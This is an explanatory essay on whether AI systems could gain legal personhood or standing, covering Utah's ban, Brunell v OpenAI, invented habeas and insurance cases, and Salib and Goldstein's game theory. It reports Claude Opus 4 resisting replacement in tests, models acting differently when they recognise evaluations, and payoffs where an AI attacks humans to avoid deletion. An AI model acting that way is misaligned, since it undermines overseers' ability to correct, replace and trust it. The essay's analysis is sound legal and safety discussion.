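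In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that the legislature had taken over the judges' work in breach of the state constitution's separation of powers. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the challengers lacked standing and that the case raised a political question. In May the trial judge dismissed the suit as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. The Regulatory Review still described the case as pending in June 2026, possibly because of an appeal.

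Someone who sought habeas corpus for an animal in Utah and was refused because of the statute would be in a stronger position to challenge it, because the injury would no longer be hypothetical. Other petitioners can file in a state without a ban. Claggett hopes to remove that option too, by persuading Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide.

### Object, fictional person or full person

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) compares three ways to classify more advanced AI systems, as objects, fictional persons or non-fictional persons, by how coherent each would keep the law over the long term. A fictional person, such as a company, is one that the law creates for convenience. Its rights are "derogable", meaning that the law can limit or withdraw them. A non-fictional person, such as a human being, has some rights that the law may not take away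 and the holder cannot waive.

| Classification | Existing example | Who could sue | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A car, or any AI system today | Only its owner or another person | None of its own |
| Fictional person | A company | Humans acting on its behalf | Contract, property and others that the law can withdraw |
| Non-fictional person | A human being | The AI system itself, or a next friend | Core rights that the law cannot withdraw, including life, habeas corpus and freedom from slavery |

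The middle option has the longest history of support. Lawrence Solum, who wrote a pioneering article on AI personhood in 1992, told Kaste that the law could make AI systems "limited-purpose legal persons" tomorrow if someone wanted it to. They could sue, be sued and own shares. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused. Ehrett reports that the idea met widespread backlash and has not reappeared in the parliament's later resolutions.

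An AI system might get some of the same benefits without any new legal status. AI Frontiers points out that the existing bans do not settle whether AI agents may run a company. A company run this way could own property and go to court on the agents' decisions, but the rights would belong to the company, and its owner could shut it down. Ohio's bill would forbid the arrangement, at least where the AI held a corporate office.

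Alexander and colleagues think treating AI systems as objects was adequate for the systems of 2025. For some advanced and clearly individual future systems, they tentatively prefer the third option. Only that option would give an AI system a right against confinement that did not depend on its usefulness to others, which is the right Somerset's godparents sought for him. It would also be the hardest to reverse. A company could copy such a system a million times, and AI Frontiers raises concerns about what would happen if every copy could vote. Legal coherence is therefore a poor guide on its own, because a consistent law could still give a great deal of power to whoever owned the most computers.

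Alexander and colleagues also argue that hybrids of the three will fail. Some European scholars have proposed reviving one from Roman law, under which a slave was both a person and a thing and could trade with funds the master had set aside. The philosopher David Gunkel, who described the proposal to Kaste, is uncomfortable with it. English law offers some evidence about how such a hybrid fares. Between Butts v Penny in 1677 and Somerset's release in 1772, judges treated enslaved people as merchandise in some cases and as servants in others. Their rulings were as incoherent as Alexander and colleagues would predict, but the arrangement lasted 95 years.

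## What a test case for an AI system would need

In March 2026 Seth Brunell, who is not a lawyer, went to Vermont Superior Court on behalf of AI systems, seeking an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. He said he had found four "entities" in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, that the update would harm or destroy, and that he was acting as their guardian. Judge Daniel Richardson refused to grant the order in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026).

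Richardson said Brunell had assumed that the entities were autonomous beings with free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its own software, and that they could appoint him. He also found no legal relationship between Brunell and the entities, and said that one person generally cannot sue over another's rights. Brunell's own loss seemed to be financial, which did not justify an emergency order. Richardson offered a fuller hearing once Brunell had served OpenAI with the papers, but no later ruling is known.

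Brunell sought an injunction, an order forbidding someone to do something, rather than habeas corpus. A habeas petitioner would face most of the same questions and a few more, because the writ also requires a detention that the court can end and somewhere for the prisoner to go.

### Which thing is the claimant?

James Somerset was one identifiable man, held in irons on a ship, but a petition on behalf of an AI system has to specify whether it concerns the weights, a running copy or a persistent agent. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. They are stored in a file whether or not anyone is using it. A running copy is a process on a computer that uses the weights, for instance to hold one conversation. A persistent agent is a program built around a model that keeps its own memory and tasks for weeks or months.

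A court could easily identify a model's weights, but nothing happens in a stored file, so it is hard to see how confinement could be bad for it. One set of weights can also be sold as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, explains that these two Claude models are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A petition for Fable would presumably cover Mythos if the claimant were the weights, but perhaps not if it were the character that users talk to.

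A running copy at least does something, and it may be the part of an AI system that has experiences, if any part does. But most conversations would end before a judge could read the petition. A company may also run thousands of copies at once, and they might disagree about whether to sue.

A persistent agent is the most promising claimant because it has its own history and lasts long enough for a hearing. It also comes closest to the clearly individual systems for which Alexander and colleagues would consider full personhood. But the owner could replace its model with a newer one and keep the memory, and the court would then have to decide whether the claimant still existed.

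### Who could speak for it?

The next friend's relationship with the claimant can matter, as Brunell found. A user could point to months of conversation, but so could many other users of the same model. The developer knows the model best, but it is also the party confining it. A former employee who had worked on the model might be the best choice. This would matter less in a state like Michigan, where anyone may apply on the claimant's behalf.

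Unlike an elephant, an AI system can say whether it wants to sue, and its answer could hurt the petition. Anthropic interviews its models when it retires them, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes Opus 3 as saying it was "at peace with my own retirement". A next friend who sued to reverse that retirement would have to persuade the judge to disregard the client's statement, and would then find it hard to rely on anything else the client had said.

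### Detention and release

Habeas corpus deals with physical restraint. For a model, the closest equivalent is the security that stops anyone, including the model, from copying its weights off the company's computers. But a petition against that security would challenge a protection against theft and against AI systems escaping human control. Making an agent work without a break would be a better restraint to challenge, since the owner controls the agent continuously. Retraining and deletion fit habeas corpus poorly because they change or destroy the claimant without confining it.

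The owner's return would simply state that the system is its property and that the law lets it run the system as it likes. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want that law changed, but they agree in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law owners may delete their programs and do almost anything else with them. A judge who required an answer would therefore probably get a legally sufficient one, as with the zoos.

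Release is harder still, because Somerset could walk out of the courtroom, but a model needs computers, electricity and somebody to pay for both. The judge could order the company to publish the weights, which would free the model from its owner but also let any stranger retrain it, and might endanger the public. Or a trustee could run the model in a kind of sanctuary, but the owner would object, as in Kiko's case, that this only replaced one custody with another.

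Someone would also have to fund the sanctuary. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with the number of models. Storing the weights is much cheaper, but it would not make a model any freer.

### Proof that the system has interests

Unlike a chimpanzee, an AI system can give eloquent testimony about itself, but its developer has trained it on human writing and then on how to talk about itself. A court would have trouble telling whether the system was reporting on itself or only saying what it had learned to say.

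Training can lead a model either to claim or to deny that it is conscious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured trained denial of consciousness in 115 models, and objects that a company which trains denial is defining a less powerful party's inner life "by fiat". If that is right, a model's denial is poor evidence for the owner. But a model trained on a lot of fiction about unhappy robots might claim to suffer without suffering, so its complaint would not be good evidence for the petitioner either. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title, which leaves open what larger models might report.

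Some recent models would make awkward witnesses. *Claude Opus 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, because it could not introspect. An opposing lawyer could easily elicit that answer and use it to challenge the model's testimony. The petitioner could correctly reply that the answer might also come from training, but that would not make the testimony more useful.

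The answers also change with the setting. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) studied the tendency of some Claude models to drift into spiritual talk. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 5% of the time when two copies talked to each other, but 98% of the time in a monologue. An expert witness who had run only one of those tests could honestly have testified to either figure, depending on which one they ran.

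A further problem with a court-ordered interview is that the model might recognise it as a test. In its safety audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for this using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. A judge would want to know how far, and in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic hardly estimated either.

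Behaviour is better evidence than statements alone. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares a model's stated preferences with its behaviour, and *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) examines whether models' preferences are coherent or only imitated. If a model kept making the same choice even when it had to give something up, and however the experimenter worded the task, it would probably have a stable preference. That would not settle whether frustrating the preference is bad for the model, since a chess program also pursues its aim consistently.

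Anthropic has also used probes to look for patterns linked to emotions in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the welfare chapter in its report on the model, the model's stated preferences correlated with those patterns, and its answers were harder to sway than earlier models'. Evidence from internal activity is the most useful kind for a petitioner because it does not depend on taking the model's word. It isn't conclusive, because a model may need an internal representation of fear to write well about frightened people.

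Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that would be the defendant, and that company can alter the model whose behaviour would be the evidence. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and, when it had no better option, misbehaved to avoid it. Anthropic says part of the remedy is "training models to relate to such circumstances in more positive ways". That is sensible safety work, but it would also remove the behaviour a petitioner would want to show the judge.

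Using another AI system as an expert or next friend would not solve this problem. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models act with apparent concern for one another, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of it toward their own model families. The paper calls it "uncertain and contested" whether models have welfare interests. On present evidence, a petitioner could show that the question is serious, but could not show that models have such interests.

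### An invented petition against deletion

In an invented case, a company called Halden retires a model named Wren and announces that it will erase the weights, including every backup, in sixty days. In its retirement interview, Wren did not object to retirement but said it hoped someone would keep its weights. Ruth Okafor, an engineer who worked on Wren for two years and then left, petitions for habeas corpus as its next friend. She files in a state that has no statute against AI personhood and whose constitution protects the common-law writ.

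Okafor has chosen her state well, and her relationship with Wren is much better than Brunell's with his four entities. Her request also matches what Wren said. The petition would still most likely fail at the first step, because no American court has accepted that a nonhuman can obtain the writ.

If the judge assumes for the sake of argument that Wren is a person, Halden replies that it is not detaining anybody, because no copy of Wren is running and the company wants to delete the file, not keep it. Okafor's best answer comes from Somerset's case. Mansfield judged the detention by its purpose, which was to sell Somerset abroad, and she argues that Halden is likewise holding Wren in order to destroy it.

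Somerset was in irons when his godparents applied for a writ of habeas corpus, and discharging him ended both his confinement and the threatened voyage. Discharging Wren would change nothing, because a file cannot leave. Okafor wants an order forbidding Halden to delete Wren, but deletion is not detention in any sense that habeas corpus can remedy. It is closer to killing if Wren can be killed, and otherwise it is the disposal of property.

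An injunction would suit Okafor better. She would have to show harm that money could not repair, and erasing the last copy could not be undone. But she would also have to show that the erasure would harm Wren and that she is entitled to sue over it, the same difficulties Brunell faced.

This makes the deletion petition a poor test case even with sympathetic facts. A judge could dismiss it because there is no detention, without ruling on personhood. Halden could also end the case by agreeing to keep the file, and Okafor ought to accept, since that is all Wren asked for. A petition on behalf of an agent whose owner kept it running and working despite its objections would at least involve a continuing restraint, though the owner could still rely on property rights.

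A plaintiff would have nothing to sue Anthropic over at present, because it has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it only stops offering it generally. *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, and Opus 3 is still available to paying users despite its retirement. A real case seems most likely to arise if the company fails, because the promise does not cover what happens then, and creditors might treat the weights as an asset to sell or an expense to cut.

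### An invented claim for destroyed copies

This second case is also invented, and nobody in it sets out to help an AI system. A shipping company uses 200 persistent agents, each with a year's memory of particular customers. Its insurance policy pays £50,000 for any agent the company has to destroy to save the others, but nothing for an agent that becomes obsolete. When a malicious program gets into the system, an engineer erases 30 agents and their backups to stop it spreading. The next day he erases ten more, although a security firm has already contained the attack. The company claims £2 million for all 40 agents.

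The insurers refuse to pay. They have discovered that most of the 40 agents ran on an old model and that the company planned to replace them within a month. Those agents would then have been worth nothing, whereas each agent erased in an emergency was worth £50,000. The insurers also say that the engineer could have isolated the infected agents instead.

The court can decide this without asking whether an agent has interests. The judge would ask whether the policy covered the loss and whether erasing the agents was necessary. The last ten erasures would be the hardest to justify, like the drownings on the Zong after the rain. Both sides would describe the agents as property, because the company's claim depends on it and the insurers sold the policy on that basis. If a clean backup turned up, the judge would probably reduce the award to the cost of restoring it. That makes sense for property,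 but it would not satisfy someone who thought that erasing the agent had wronged it.

The insurers' barrister might borrow Pigot's argument of 1783 and say that no emergency could justify the erasures. The insurers would then have to prove that the agents had interests, which could unsettle every similar policy they had sold. They could win more simply by proving that there had been room on another server. Lawyers would later cite the judge's description of the agents as property, even though it would only be an assumption that nobody had disputed.

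The comparison with the Zong is limited because nobody knows whether the shipping company's AI agents have any interests to disregard. Everyone in court in 1783 knew that the captives were human beings, and the wrong lay in disregarding that. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* rejects analogies with oppressed people for a different reason, which is that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable and may end up more powerful than the people who now control them.

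Still, an insurance claim like this is more likely than a habeas petition to produce the first judgment on what an AI agent is. The company has standing to sue for its own money, so the case needs no next friend or theory of personhood. The agents' logs would go into evidence, along with any messages in which they objected. If legislators objected to what the evidence showed, they could follow Parliament's 1794 example and bar insurance payments for agents that their owners destroy. That would remove the financial motive for destroying agents without granting them legal personhood.

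### Suing early

A campaigner who wants to sue now can argue that the record a suit produces is worth having even if the suit fails. A company that had to answer a petition would have to state on oath what it does with its models and by what right. The most valuable evidence would be unpublished material, above all the instructions and training data that shape how a model talks about itself. Companies often retrain and replace models, so a campaigner who waits ten years may find that the evidence is gone.

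Ehrett also quotes a moral argument from the former judge Katherine Forrest, which he opposes. She imagines an AI system that convinces a court it can think and is unhappy, and asks whether the answer should be "Too bad, you are effectively chattel". It would be better if judges thought about this before such a claimant appears. Ehrett expects some jurisdiction to recognise AI rights sooner or later, and thinks the cause will attract far more money than chimpanzee rights ever did.

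Early litigation would be worthwhile only if a court let a case reach the evidence stage, because a suit dismissed on the papers gets publicity but produces hardly any record. Experience is discouraging, since the Nonhuman Rights Project has never reached that stage and Brunell got a three-page ruling. The judges would also have to learn something that researchers could not find out by asking, and at least one company already publishes welfare assessments of its models.

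### Waiting for a better claimant

The first AI system to have its case decided may be a weak claimant, and the result would constrain later, stronger ones. The animal suits left adverse precedents and helped provoke Utah's ban on AI personhood. A well-publicised suit for a chatbot that disowns its testimony could help similar bills pass elsewhere.

If tools for reading a model's internal activity become reliable, a petitioner in a few years could also present much better evidence than a transcript. An advocate who agrees with Alexander and colleagues that object status suited the systems of 2025 has little reason to risk an unfavorable precedent by bringing a case for one of today's models.

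Waiting makes sense only if a better claimant is coming and a defeat would do lasting damage. It also depends on other people waiting, which is the weakest part of the plan. Anyone can file a suit, and Brunell did so without a lawyer and apparently without a strategy. Legislators are not waiting either. And if some present systems do have interests, the delay harms them. On balance, waiting to file a habeas petition still looks better than filing one now, because a court is so unlikely to reach the evidence that would justify it. The argument for waiting is less persuasive when somebody else has already started a suit that one could join, as Sharp did when he brought a shorthand writer to the Zong hearing.

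### Contract and property rights instead

For the sake of human safety, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. Companies already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein have in mind systems at least as capable as people, whose goals partly conflict with ours, and they don't ask whether such systems are conscious.

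They argue from game theory. At present an owner has every reason to shut down or reprogram a system with the wrong goals, and the system has every reason to prevent it. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, first without any AI rights and then with only a basic right against deletion and similar treatment. In the second game, humans may exploit the AI by making it work for them. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

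| Law | AI's choice | Humans attack or exploit | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | Attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| No rights | Leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |
| Basic right only | Attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Basic right only | Obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Without rights, the AI does better by attacking, whether or not the humans attack. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Punishing the AI for attacking would not help, because it already expects deletion.

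A right against deletion changes one cell of the payoff matrix. Humans still do best by exploiting the AI, but an exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. If obeying brought it only 900, it would attack. Salib and Goldstein call such an arrangement fragile, and add that humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring the right as AI systems became more capable. For anyone whose aim is safety, this is a serious objection to building a test case around deletion.

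Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. An AI might supply a medical discovery in return for computing power to use as it liked, and the two sides could then trade again. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the prospect of future trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side. A surprise attack worth 5,000 would then be worse than peace. But a side that expected to be attacked would still do better by attacking (1,000 instead of 0), so peace would require each side to expect it from the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal does not remove the danger, and that a contract not to destroy each other would be useless because nobody would be left to sue.

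The proposal's large advantage over a habeas petition is that nobody has to prove what an AI system feels. It might even have helped Wren, which could have paid for its own storage if it had owned anything. But the proposal works only if AI systems have goals stable enough for future trade to matter to them, and people have something to offer in return. Salib and Goldstein think people will for a long time, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to humans and doing what it does best. The systems also must not be so powerful that they would lose little by attacking people. And the law would have to limit ownership, since an agent has nothing to trade with if a company owns all its time and earnings.

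That last change would almost certainly require legislation, which looks politically difficult. *Beyond Mimicry* cites surveys from 2021 to 2023 in which 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on developing it.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, suggests a more modest route through existing company law. An AI system would operate through a company with a defined purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The holding company would be ultimately liable and could reverse the arrangement. A pilot using European limited companies is in development. A government seems much more likely to tolerate this. But the arrangement reassures humans because they can take the powers back, and on Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, an AI would not give up much in return for rights it expected to lose.

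### Rejecting AI personhood

Some critics think the effort to win legal standing for AI rests on a mistake. *Tool or Colleague?* argues that ordinary descriptions of AI create the illusion of a person. Once people say that a model "learns" or "hallucinates", they half accept that it has a mind and then mistake its unpredictability for a will. The essay contrasts arguments for AI personhood with Christopher Stone's 1972 proposal to give legal rights to trees and rivers. Stone wanted people to use the law to express their own values about nature, whereas advocates of AI personhood more often claim that AI already behaves like a person and that the law must recognize it as one.

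The essay quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who wrote that it is impossible "to treat something as both a tool and a colleague". That may be true of how one person deals with another, but the law allows a company to be a legal person even though its shareholders own it and use it to make money. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also holds up fairly well against this criticism, because it depends on how AI systems behave and would make sense even if they had no minds.

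The criticism is more serious for a habeas petition. If fluent talk is all that makes an AI system seem to have interests, the petitioner has no case. But this would justify refusing personhood permanently only if the talk were the only evidence there will ever be. The work on behaviour and internal activity has not shown that models have interests, but it could in principle provide evidence either way, and a critic who rules it out in advance is relying on a definition.

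Ehrett objects to the consequences of AI personhood. Besides the risk that companies would use it to escape liability, he fears that it would entrench the political power of developers, who would control the new persons. He also thinks that if people come to value one another for cognitive ability, they will think less of disabled people. The fear about power is well founded wherever the developer could still retrain the claimant and so shape what it says and wants. The fear about disability applies if judges make rights depend on intelligence, as a petition modelled on the chimpanzee suits would invite them to do. It has much less force against a right to enforce a contract, which companies already have and which does not depend on intelligence.
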